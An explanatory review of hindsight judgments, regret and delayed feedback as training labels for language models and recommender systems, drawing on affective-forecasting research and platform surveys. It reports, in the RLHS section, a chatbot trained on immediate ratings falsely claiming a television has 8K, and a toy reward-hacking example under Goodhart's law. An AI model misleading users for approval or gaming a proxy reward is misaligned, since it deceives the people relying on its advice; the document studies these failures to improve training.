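# Hindsight judgments, regret and delayed feedback as training labels for reflective preferences

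## What is a hindsight label, and what is it meant to measure?

Developers train chatbots and recommender systems partly on people's judgments of what those systems produce. Most of these are judgments of immediate approval, which people give on the spot, for example by clicking a thumbs-up under an answer or choosing between two drafts. A hindsight label is a judgment that someone gives later, after learning (or seeing in a simulation) how an output, a choice or an experience turned out, and that developers then use as training data. Developers want such labels because people change their minds about advice once they have acted on it, and the later opinion may be closer to what they would have wanted all along had they known more. Finding out whether it is closer means studying memory, luck and survey practice as much as machine learning.

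Suppose a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot about three models. The chatbot praises one and lists 8K among its features, so she gives the conversation five stars and buys the television. At home, she finds that it doesn't have 8K.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with 200 online participants. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features the shop page did not show. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose to keep the product or return it. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, with another language model simulating the customers. In that group, the average rating fell from 3.74 the first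 time to 2.65 the second, and the regret rate, measured by returns, was 0.64.

There are four different things in this story that one might call "how good the advice was":

1. The immediate rating, five stars. The shopper has not seen the television yet, so she is rating a forecast.
2. The later rating, perhaps two stars. This is the hindsight label.
3. The objective result, which follows from a rule that someone fixed beforehand. Liang and colleagues scored a participant 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 where $1,200 would have done gives 0.8.
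4. What the shopper would want if she were fully informed. This is her reflective preference, and nobody observes it.

Immediate ratings in the experiment were much more favorable than the objective results. The group that gave 3.74 out of 5 had an average score of −0.16, worse than if all of them had gone home without buying. The objective result can also differ from the reflective preference, though this is easier to overlook. Suppose the shopper discovers that from her sofa she cannot tell 8K from the ordinary format. She still scores −1 under the rule, yet with full information she might have chosen exactly this set. That could not happen in the experiment because the researchers gave each participant the requirement, whereas real customers decide on their own requirements and are sometimes wrong about them.

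### From a rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of using such ratings to shape a model's behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe using these steps to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, an old model but still the clearest example of the method.

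1. Developers start from a language model that can follow instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who among other things wrote sample answers, and trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. People compare answers. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number.
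3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well.

The middle step usually fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula puts the probability that a person prefers A at 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). This is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 88 percent when A leads by 2 points. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Developers can also use star ratings, as Lambert explains, by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a lower-rated one. In the last step, developers normally subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting too far from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models'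 output probabilities.

A hindsight label changes only the middle step, and the other steps can stay the same. It records which answer a person preferred after living with the result, rather than when she first read it. For InstructGPT, contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written, so they didn't have to live with the results. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure captures the stated preferences of a particular group, not "human values" in general.

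The reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that nobody can measure. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

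*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the mechanism with a toy example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60 percent acceptability and 40 percent a spurious score for some quality that merely looks good. Suppose, for illustration, that only the rare answer has this quality, so the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales, where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

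| Optimisation | Average reward | Average acceptability | Share of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| Moderate (λ = 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| Hard (λ = 0.02) | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

The reward rises with each row of the table. Acceptability also rises at first, because the good common answer becomes more likely relative to the mediocre one, but then it falls sharply. The flaw hardly mattered before training because the model almost never gave the answer that exploits it.

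In the television case, the rare answer is the false "yes, it has 8K". Liang and colleagues argue that immediate ratings particularly encourage this kind of answer. Advice is valuable mostly for its consequences. A person who rates it before the consequences arrive has to predict them, and the advice itself influences the prediction. Optimising the rating therefore favours advice that makes people expect too much. If the shopper rates the advice after opening the box, the false claim no longer raises the rating. Goodhart's law still applies, because later satisfaction is also a proxy, and a system that optimises it hard enough may find ways of raising it that have little to do with good advice.

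A reward model may fit its labels badly, and the labels themselves may not capture what people want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes both problems in a single "proxy gap", the true objective minus the proxy reward. Hindsight labels are meant to address the second problem. The first depends largely on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the true improvement training can achieve grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model is allowed to drift from the starting model, measured as KL divergence. If developers allow more drift than the data support, the true objective may start to fall.

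The logarithm is mildly good news for anyone collecting slow, scarce labels. Taken at face value, the formula implies that cutting the number of comparisons from 300,000 (the largest set in the experiments) to 3,000 lowers √log M by only about a fifth. But Aouad and colleagues generated their comparisons from the same large model that defined the true reward, so their labels measured the right thing by construction. A million immediate ratings of television advice would measure very precisely what shoppers think before the television arrives, but not what they think after using it.

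### The informed adviser

A hindsight label is meant to measure reflective preference, which is what a person would want after adequate information and thought. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gave the idea a form that philosophers still use. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, along with faultless reasoning about means and ends. This idealized version of A, called A+, is then asked what he would want A to want if he were in A's position. Railton doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because their needs can differ. For example, A may badly need information that A+ already has.

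Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but does not know it. Milk would make him worse, while clear liquids, which he finds distasteful, would soon make him better. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want the clear liquids. For Railton, the facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the liquids good for him. Lonnie-Plus knows those facts, but his advice does not make the liquids good.

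Hindsight plays a modest role in Railton's argument. He remarks that our wants often reflect "ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration, as hindsight attests". So hindsight can reveal that a want was mistaken without revealing what the person should have wanted instead. The morning after drinking the milk, Lonnie knows that it disagreed with him, but he may still have no idea that he was dehydrated, and may conclude that he should have had soup. Similarly, the shopper has now lived with one television but knows nothing new about the two she left in the shop.

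No dataset contains reflective preferences, because the person who would have to supply the judgment does not exist. Developers cannot solve this by giving real people more and more information, because, as Railton notes, the information may change the wants that one set out to measure, and even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to affect the answers. A shopper who spends a month reading about display panels may become an enthusiast whose verdict is little evidence of what the earlier, busier shopper needed. Outside observers may also be unable to infer what an idealised person would want. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) imagines David, who does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment, and doubts that observers can work out whether an idealised David would want him to go. Philosophers also dispute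 whether an idealised self has any authority over the actual one. Every available training label is therefore a proxy, and one can claim only that hindsight labels are closer to reflective preferences than immediate approval is.

### Kinds of hindsight label

The most obvious source of hindsight labels is a follow-up survey that asks for a rating after some time has passed. It can also ask about regret directly, for example whether the person would make the same choice again. Another source is reversals, such as returning a television or cancelling a subscription. Reversals take more effort than star ratings, so people are less likely to make them carelessly, but many people keep a disappointing product because returning it is a nuisance. Reversals are also possible only when people can undo the choice. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel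 behavior*, point out that buyers can often get their money back for a product but can't recover an evening spent driving across town to a poor restaurant. Finally, developers can simulate the outcome and show it to an evaluator before asking for a rating, as Liang and colleagues did in training.

The delay between an answer and the user's judgment of it can run from seconds to years. The shortest delay is the wait for the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asked for a yes or no, got something longer, and complained. The training method shows the model the complaint along with the original conversation, recomputes the probability of each piece of the old answer, and treats the pieces whose probability drops as the ones at fault. This is hindsight only in a weak sense, since the user has read the answer but not yet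 acted on it. If the user had run a piece of code and pasted back the error message, the reply would contain a real result. Judging advice about which television to buy takes a few weeks. Judging advice about a degree course takes years, and by then much besides the advice has affected the outcome.

Labels also differ in what they are about, and this difference probably causes the most confusion. Suppose the chatbot had correctly said that the resolution was not specified, and the shopper had bought the television anyway. She might now enjoy the television, think her decision careless, and have no complaint about the adviser. A single star rating combines her judgments of the experience, the decision and the adviser. The reward model needs a judgment of the adviser's output, so the wording of the question matters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell,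 Knox and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgments in RLHF as survey measurements rather than readings of a fixed inner preference. In some of its settings, changing only the question shifted which behaviour people preferred. "How satisfied are you with the television?" and "How good was the advice?" will probably produce different datasets.

### Three meanings of regret

The word "regret" turns up throughout this literature in senses that have little to do with each other. Felt regret is the unpleasant judgment that one would be better off had one chosen differently. A person arrives at it after the fact and can report it, so it is a hindsight judgment. (The regret rate of Liang and colleagues is strictly a return rate, from which one infers the feeling.)

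In decision theory, regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one taken. Regret-based preference models bring this idea into reinforcement learning. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) defines the regret of a step as the best total reward one could expect before it, minus the best one can still expect after taking it. Two routes may have earned the same reward so far and yet have regrets of 0 and 4, because one leads towards the goal and the other away from it. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, on the view that annotators judge a line of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the alternatives were. Despite its name, regret in this sense involves foresight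 rather than hindsight. In research on online learning, regret is the cumulative reward that an algorithm loses over many rounds while it finds out which options are best.

Only felt regret can serve as a hindsight label, and it can differ from computed regret. A shopper who bought the best set in a poor shop has zero computed regret over the sets on offer but may still feel cheated. A shopper who never hears about the better set on the next shelf has positive computed regret but is content.

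## How well do people predict what they will later be glad of?

The case for training on later judgments rests on three premises:

1. When a person makes a choice or rates advice on the spot, she relies on a forecast of how she will feel about the result.
2. People make systematic errors in such forecasts.
3. The person who judges afterwards no longer has to forecast.

If all three are true, the later judgment should come closer to what she would have wanted with full information.

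The first premise fits advice better than it fits other things that people rate. Someone rating a joke has already heard it and reacted, whereas someone rating advice usually has to predict both facts and her own feelings. The television shopper predicted that the set would have 8K and that she would enjoy owning it. The chatbot misled her about the resolution, so the experiment by Liang and colleagues is mainly evidence of factual error. Anyone could have corrected that error by checking the manufacturer's specifications, but not used them to check how much she would enjoy the set. A prediction of how one will feel about a future event is called an affective forecast, and it can be wrong even when every fact is right. If people forecast their feelings well, developers could replace many hindsight labels with fact-checking.

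### The impact bias

The best-known error in affective forecasts is the impact bias, where people overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect them. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) mention people who overestimate how much pleasure a new car will bring and might do better to spend the money on something else.

One proposed reason people overestimate how happy or unhappy an event will make them is focalism, the tendency to think only about that event and forget everything else that will be going on. Football fans who imagine their team winning a big game don't also imagine the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) add a second cause, which is that people fail to account for how well they will cope. People are good at explaining away failures and finding advantages in what they are stuck with, but they mostly don't notice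 themselves doing it, so they leave it out of their predictions. Focalism can inflate forecasts of both joy and misery, while neglect of coping affects only forecasts of misery, because people don't need to cope with good news.

In their tenure study, Gilbert and colleagues sent questionnaires to 97 current and 123 former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. Of the 123, the university had given 92 tenure (a permanent post) and refused 31. The current assistant professors predicted how happy they would be in general, from 1 to 7, at various times after being given or refused tenure. The former ones reported how happy they were. Replies came from 33 current assistant professors, 47 former ones with tenure and 20 without.

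| Decision and time since | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure granted, up to 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Tenure denied, up to 5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted, 6–10 years | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Tenure denied, 6–10 years | 4.97 | 5.23 |

For the first five years, the forecasters expected success and failure to differ by 2.48 points. The reported difference was 0.53, too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Forecasts for the later period were about right. The evidence is weaker than the result's fame suggests, because only seven of the respondents had been denied tenure in the previous five years. The forecasters and the former assistant professors were also different people, and perhaps those who would have minded failure most had worked hardest to avoid it.

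To get around that problem, Gilbert and colleagues followed the same people through an event they could not control. They questioned 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, and reached 25 of them by telephone a month later. The winner's supporters were about as happy as they had expected. The losing candidate's supporters had predicted a happiness of 4.07 but reported 5.33. They also expected the winner, George Bush, to be a better governor than they had before the election, rating him 3.60 out of 7 instead of 2.93, although he had not yet taken office.

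A third study, of students' romantic breakups, also found that people recovered better than others expected. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies, the average bias, expressed as a correlation, was 0.38 to 0.41 for bad events and only 0.02 to 0.12 for good ones. People could show this pattern because they overlooked coping, but also because they believed the bad events were bigger. A laboratory experiment tested coping more directly by giving students a disappointing verdict on their personality. Among students with a high opinion of themselves, those who thought the verdict came from a computer program felt better a few minutes later than those who thought it came from two experienced clinicians, because the computer was easier to dismiss. Students who only predicted their reactions did not reliably expect the source to make a difference. The groups were small, some with only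 five people.

Such errors do limited harm in training data that consist of comparisons. The assistant professors exaggerated the difference between tenure and denial, but they got the order right, and a reward model that learns from "A is better than B" uses only the order. Exaggeration matters more when someone weighs a risk against a safe alternative. Suppose an academic can take a post with an even chance of tenure, or a secure job in which her happiness would be 4.8. On the predicted figures for the first five years, her expected happiness in the post is 4.66, so she should turn it down. On the reported figures it is 4.98, so she should take it, and an adviser trained on her forecasts would learn to be too cautious.

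### Did people misunderstand the question?

In most of this research, participants imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general" some time afterwards. Later, they report how happy they are in general, and nobody mentions the event. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that many participants misread the first question. After imagining an election loss, for example, they think the question is about how they will feel about the loss. This differs from focalism, in which people understand the question but predict incorrectly.

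Levine and colleagues tested whether the wording of the question affects how accurate people's predictions appear. They studied 394 students who preferred either Barack Obama or John McCain in the 2008 presidential election. Three weeks before the election, half predicted how happy they would feel in general if Obama won, and half predicted how happy they would feel about his winning. The wording made almost no difference to the predictions, which were 7.43 and 7.50 out of 9 among Obama's supporters. In the days after the election, the researchers again varied the wording. Students who rated their general happiness reported milder feelings than they had predicted, which is the usual impact bias. When the question was about Obama's victory, McCain's supporters were as unhappy as they had predicted and Obama's supporters were slightly happier than they had predicted. Predictions correlated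 0.89 with answers to the specific question and 0.30 with answers to the general one. The 0.89 correlation somewhat overstates how well students predicted their own feelings, because it pools the two groups, and it takes little self-knowledge to predict that Obama's supporters would be happier about his victory than McCain's.

A study of exam grades shows that much of the bias may come from misreading the question. Most of the students got a lower grade than they had expected. Those asked the usual question had predicted that their general happiness in this case would be 4.42 out of 9, but they later reported 6.36, an error of 1.94 points. Other students first answered two short questions that clarified what "in general" meant, and their error was only 0.63 points, about two thirds smaller. Students' predictions of how they would feel about the grade itself were about right on average (4.34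 predicted, 4.04 reported), but individual predictions were often wrong and correlated only 0.31 with what the same students later felt. Levine and colleagues note that this is partly because "lower than expected" covered everything from a near miss to a fail.

They then pooled 84 earlier studies. When researchers asked about general feelings after a delay, the average overestimate was 0.80 standard deviations, a large effect. It was 0.37 for specific questions asked after a delay, 0.16 for general questions asked immediately after the event, and −0.01 for specific questions asked immediately.

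In *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013), Wilson and Gilbert accused Levine and colleagues of leaving out studies that contradicted them, classifying studies badly, miscoding some, and averaging over conditions that experimenters had designed to have opposite effects. Their recalculation raised the 0.37 to 0.53 and the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), Levine, Lench and colleagues replied that each of these averages came from only about seven studies and that their critics had recoded individual studies without stating a general rule. The exact figures for specific questions are therefore not very reliable. Neither side disputes that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness once some time has passed.

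The 2013 reply also contains a new experiment, which is more informative than the dispute over coding. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a 9-point scale. Other people read the article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not reliably different from the prediction. Those who first answered two questions about how well written and how absorbing the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. The forecasters predicted the immediate reaction fairly well but underestimated how quickly it would fade.

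A research summary reposted by Grantome describes preliminary findings by Lench and Levine that people overestimate how often and how long they will have a feeling, but predict its intensity far better. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*, people also predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. Dore et al. (2016) point out that psychologists have paid much more attention to what makes forecasts fail than to what makes them succeed, so the literature may make people seem worse at forecasting than they are.

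The wording of the later question partly determines how wrong the earlier forecast looks in hindsight labels. If developers ask customers how happy they are these days, almost every purchase will seem to have mattered less than expected. Asking how customers feel about the purchase reminds them of it, so their answers will probably be closer to their forecasts. This second question is the natural one for judging advice, so correcting people's predictions of their own feelings is likely to improve such labels less than the tenure study suggests.

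### Other people's hindsight

If people forecast their own feelings badly, they might do better to ask someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009). Participants predicted their own enjoyment of an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction to it than from facts about it, although they expected the reverse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recount this result in *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) and observe that many recommender systems work on the same principle. These systems predict what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes who have already watched the film or read the book, so they are in effect learning from other people's hindsight.

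Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on MovieLens, a non-commercial website where members rate films and receive recommendations. For about a year from March 2023, MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate particular films they had not seen. Most ignored the question, but those who answered made 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, from 277 people, the member went on to rate the film at least a day later, typically after about two months. These forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for three recommenders that Chen and colleagues built using up to 33 million ratings.

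Members also showed hardly any impact bias. Films they expected to give five stars got 4.5 on average, those they expected to give three got 3.1, and those they expected to give half a star got 0.7. Adding a member's forecast to all the data the machines used reduced the squared prediction error by 26 percent.

Members' advantage over the recommenders narrows when the task is to rank one member's films, which is closer to what a reward model learns. Members' forecasts ordered 72 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 64 to 67 percent for the trained recommenders, but with only 77 members the difference could be chance. The recommenders also did at least as well as members on old, popular films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen, so other people's ratings after viewing are a good guide when there are many of them.

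Members' forecasts for the forgotten films correlated 0.67 with the old ratings. They could not have influenced those ratings, so this correlation cannot come from members remembering a forecast and repeating it after watching the film.

Selection is harder to rule out. Members chose what to watch, mostly films they expected to like. They later rated 10.2 percent of the films they had forecast at five stars, but only 0.6 percent of those they had forecast at one. Chen and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to rated films that resembled the unrated ones. Among films popular enough for the method to work, members' forecasts were still more accurate, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.44 to 0.54 for the machines. The correction assumes that, among films that look alike in the data, whether a member rates a film does not depend on how much she liked it. That would be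 false if people don't bother to rate dull films that they switch off partway through. The results therefore apply mainly to films that people were fairly willing to watch, and provide little evidence of how well they would predict their reaction to a film that someone else picked.

Practice may help explain why people predicted so much better in MovieLens than in the tenure study. The typical MovieLens forecast came from a member who had already rated several hundred films, while hardly anyone goes through a tenure decision often enough to learn from it. MovieLens also asks the kind of specific question on which Levine and colleagues found people accurate. It asks how good the film will be, not how happy the member will be in a month, so focalism has little effect on the forecast. A bad film also requires almost no coping. I suspect practice matters less than it seems, since the students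 in the election study had little experience of presidential elections and still did well on the specific question, but no experiment here separates the explanations.

### What the later judge still has to guess

The third premise is only partly true. An academic who failed to get tenure knows how that turned out, but to say whether she regrets not going into law, she has to imagine a legal career she never had. She may well think about the salary and forget the hours, which is focalism again, applied to the past. Regret always involves comparing what happened with an imagined alternative. Rating the outcome alone avoids this comparison but gives no information about the alternatives.

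People may also judge a choice before they know its full outcome. A month after buying a television, a shopper knows how good the picture is but can still only guess how reliable the set will be. She may misremember the experience, too. Even a settled judgment varies from one occasion to the next. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically about three years apart, they gave the same rating 49 percent of the time. The two sets of ratings put 86 percent of pairs of a member's films in the same order. The 72 percent for forecasts made before seeing the film is respectable by comparison.

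### Which decisions need hindsight?

Hindsight judgments are probably most useful for rare decisions with serious consequences, especially when people choose out of fear of a bad outcome. People have little practice with these decisions and underestimate their ability to cope, and the error can be large enough to change which option looks best. A hindsight judgment usually comes too late to help the person who makes it, so it is mainly useful for advising the next person who faces a similar decision, who probably can't predict their own reaction any better.

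For films, and probably for songs and restaurant meals, asking people beforehand is nearly as good as asking them afterwards. It is also quicker, and it yields answers about things people never try. MovieLens members made 47 forecasts for every one that Chen and colleagues could match to a later rating. Purchases such as the television lie somewhere in between. For these, developers can check the factual claims at once and ask the follow-up question only about what the specifications leave out.

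People can misjudge how much they will like even a familiar thing after repeated exposure to it. Chen and colleagues cite 1992 work by Kahneman and Snell, which found that people mispredict how their liking will change. For example, someone may know how much she will enjoy a meal tonight but have little idea whether she will still want it after a month of eating it on a diet plan.

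## How do recommender systems measure regret and later satisfaction?

Recommender systems choose the videos, posts or products that each person sees, and they learn mostly from engagement (clicks, likes, comments and viewing time). Engagement arrives even sooner than a star rating because people produce it while they are still watching, but it doesn't directly measure whether they think the time was worth it. The engineer who wrote YouTube's 2021 account of its recommendations admits to having stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language, a night that would count as a success if measured by viewing time.

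### The bowl of chips

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. The host sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, concludes that the guest loves them and refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a deliberate self. The user looks at one item after another, and each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which they call moreishness. When that happens, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. While it is interested, the deliberate self gets an average value v from each item, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For each item, the user also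 gives up W, the value of spending that time elsewhere.

A session therefore has two phases. The deliberate self is interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. Then it has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives:

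- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the deliberate self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. Suppose that W = 1, v = 1.6 and q = 0.9, and that the platform gradually makes its feed more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Average session | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 6 |
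| 0.5 | 11 items | 5 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 items | 0 |

In the last row, a session would last 19 items and leave the user 3 units worse off, so she quits. The platform records only the middle column, session length, which rises until she leaves. It could also have reached 14 items by offering better videos that held the deliberate self's interest for longer. With p at zero, 14-item sessions would give her a utility of 8.4 instead of 2, but the platform could not distinguish the two feeds by session length.

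Moreish videos may also be better videos, so a rise in p is not always harmful. If v in the example rises by 0.4 times p, utility increases from 6 to a peak of 7 at p = 0.5 and then falls. Session length keeps growing until p is about 0.91, where the user watches nearly 20 items and gains nothing. A platform that maximises engagement in this model therefore raises p past the level that is best for the user, although the early increases help.

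Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so in their model all the harm comes from misreading users' behaviour. They also assume that users know roughly what a visit will be worth to them before they open the app, although people often forecast their feelings poorly. Finally, they assume that the deliberate self's preferences are the real ones. But if the model is even roughly right, more data on session length won't help, and the platform has to ask users directly.

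### From a few answers to a ranking signal

Surveys interrupt people, and most people ignore them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5 percent of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2 percent of those questionnaires. This yields fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms extend these few answers to all their videos in four steps.

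1. **Sample some views.** Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes choosing viewing sessions at random each day. The details of sampling matter. Kuaishou asks only people who have watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so it never hears from those who swiped away at once. In Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, a team from the same company surveyed viewers of skipped videos too.
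2. **Ask one question.** Facebook Reels asks to what extent the video matches the viewer's interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. YouTube asks for one to five stars, and counts only videos with four or five as "valued watchtime". Kuaishou asks whether the viewer is satisfied and accepts "uncertain" as an answer.
3. **Train a model to predict the answer.** The model learns from the few people who replied and then estimates what everybody else would have said about every video. At Facebook, its inputs include the main ranking system's own predictions, such as how likely the viewer is to press "like". YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and uses them to check the predictions.
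4. **Add the prediction to the ranking score.** Bakhshi and colleagues leave a video's score alone when the predicted probability of a favourable answer lies between 0.38 and 0.76. Above that range the video gets a fixed bonus. Below it, the video loses points in proportion to how far it falls short.

The last step might work as follows, with invented weights. Video A has an engagement score of 0.80 but only a 0.18 probability of a favourable answer. If the penalty is half the shortfall, A's score falls by 0.10 to 0.70. Video B starts at 0.68 and has a probability of 0.80. A bonus of 0.05 raises its score to 0.73, which places it above A.

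Kuaishou's engineers worried that the survey answers were too few to have much effect on a model trained continuously on behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small, separate set of parameters on the answers and used it to shift the main ranking model towards videos that people called satisfying.

### How good are the predictions?

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. That accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in the answers, so a prediction is a poor guide to how one person will judge one video. Such predictions are more useful for ranking,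 because the system can choose from a huge number of videos. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the 10 percent of videos with the highest predictions will receive answers that average about 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean.

Facebook's newer model seems to do better. Meta compares it with an older rule that inferred interest from behaviour:

| | Older rule | Survey model |
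|---|---|---|
| Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39 percent of the answers counted as a match, so always guessing "no match" would have been right about 61 percent of the time, more often than the older rule. They also imply that the correlation between prediction and answer rose from roughly 0.14 to 0.41. Inconsistent answers partly explain a low correlation, since people don't rate even the same film consistently.

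Predicting survey answers well is useful only if the answers measure the right thing, and the platforms' researchers defend their surveys in seemingly opposite ways. Li and colleagues defend Kuaishou's questionnaire by showing that people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual. Bakhshi and colleagues defend theirs by showing that it overlaps little with engagement and so adds new information. A good survey could pass both tests if its overlap with engagement is moderate. But neither team asked viewers again a week later what they thought.

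The wording of survey questions also causes problems. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube at one point offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", presumably to distinguish degrees of satisfaction among the majority who were content. Platforms can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

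### Surveys about a video and surveys about an evening

Nearly all of these questions appear during a video or just after it, so most of what platforms call satisfaction is immediate approval. A viewer can judge a joke that soon, but she doesn't yet know whether a video about investing, or the fortieth video of the night, helped or harmed her.

Session-level surveys come closer to a hindsight label. Cunningham and colleagues mention platforms that ask about the last session when the user opens the app again, by which time she may have slept badly or missed a deadline. But her answer covers everything she saw. If she watched 40 videos and calls the evening a waste, her answer doesn't identify which videos were responsible, whereas a survey about a single video labels that video. Users who regretted the evening enough to delete the app also never see the survey.

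Answers to broader questions about satisfaction with the whole platform barely change when the ranking changes. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a large overhaul of Facebook's feed in 2018 raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent. An internal Facebook document called such measures "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". These measures can serve as an occasional check but make poor training labels.

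The survey question most useful to the company may be the one least like a hindsight judgment. Bakhshi and colleagues tried to predict whether a person would come back to watch videos the next day. Their model was right 78 percent of the time without any survey answers, and adding people's answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not change that. Adding their answers to a question about how likely they were to return for more posts like this raised accuracy to 83 percent. People who answer the second question are forecasting their own behaviour, and they can expect to return to something they wish they would leave alone.

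### Regret at eight in the evening

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, collected actual hindsight judgments, but from only 17 Android users in the United States. For a week, a study app on their phones selected some of their sessions, asked why they had opened each app, and took a screenshot every five seconds. At eight each evening, they looked through the day's screenshots and rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session". Seeing the screenshots presumably let them rely much less on memory.

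The participants rated 3,946 sessions with individual apps. Guo and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to sort 34,313 screenshots by activity, taken from 664 of these sessions on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Reddit and Snapchat. The model agreed with human coders on about 80 percent of a test sample.

People regretted sessions most when they had mainly watched recommended content or read comments. They had less regret about viewing posts from accounts they followed, and the least about searching and private messaging. Opening an app with no specific goal led to more regret than any other motive, and longer sessions also brought more regret. After accounting for duration, motive and activity, Guo and colleagues found no clear effect of which app a person had used.

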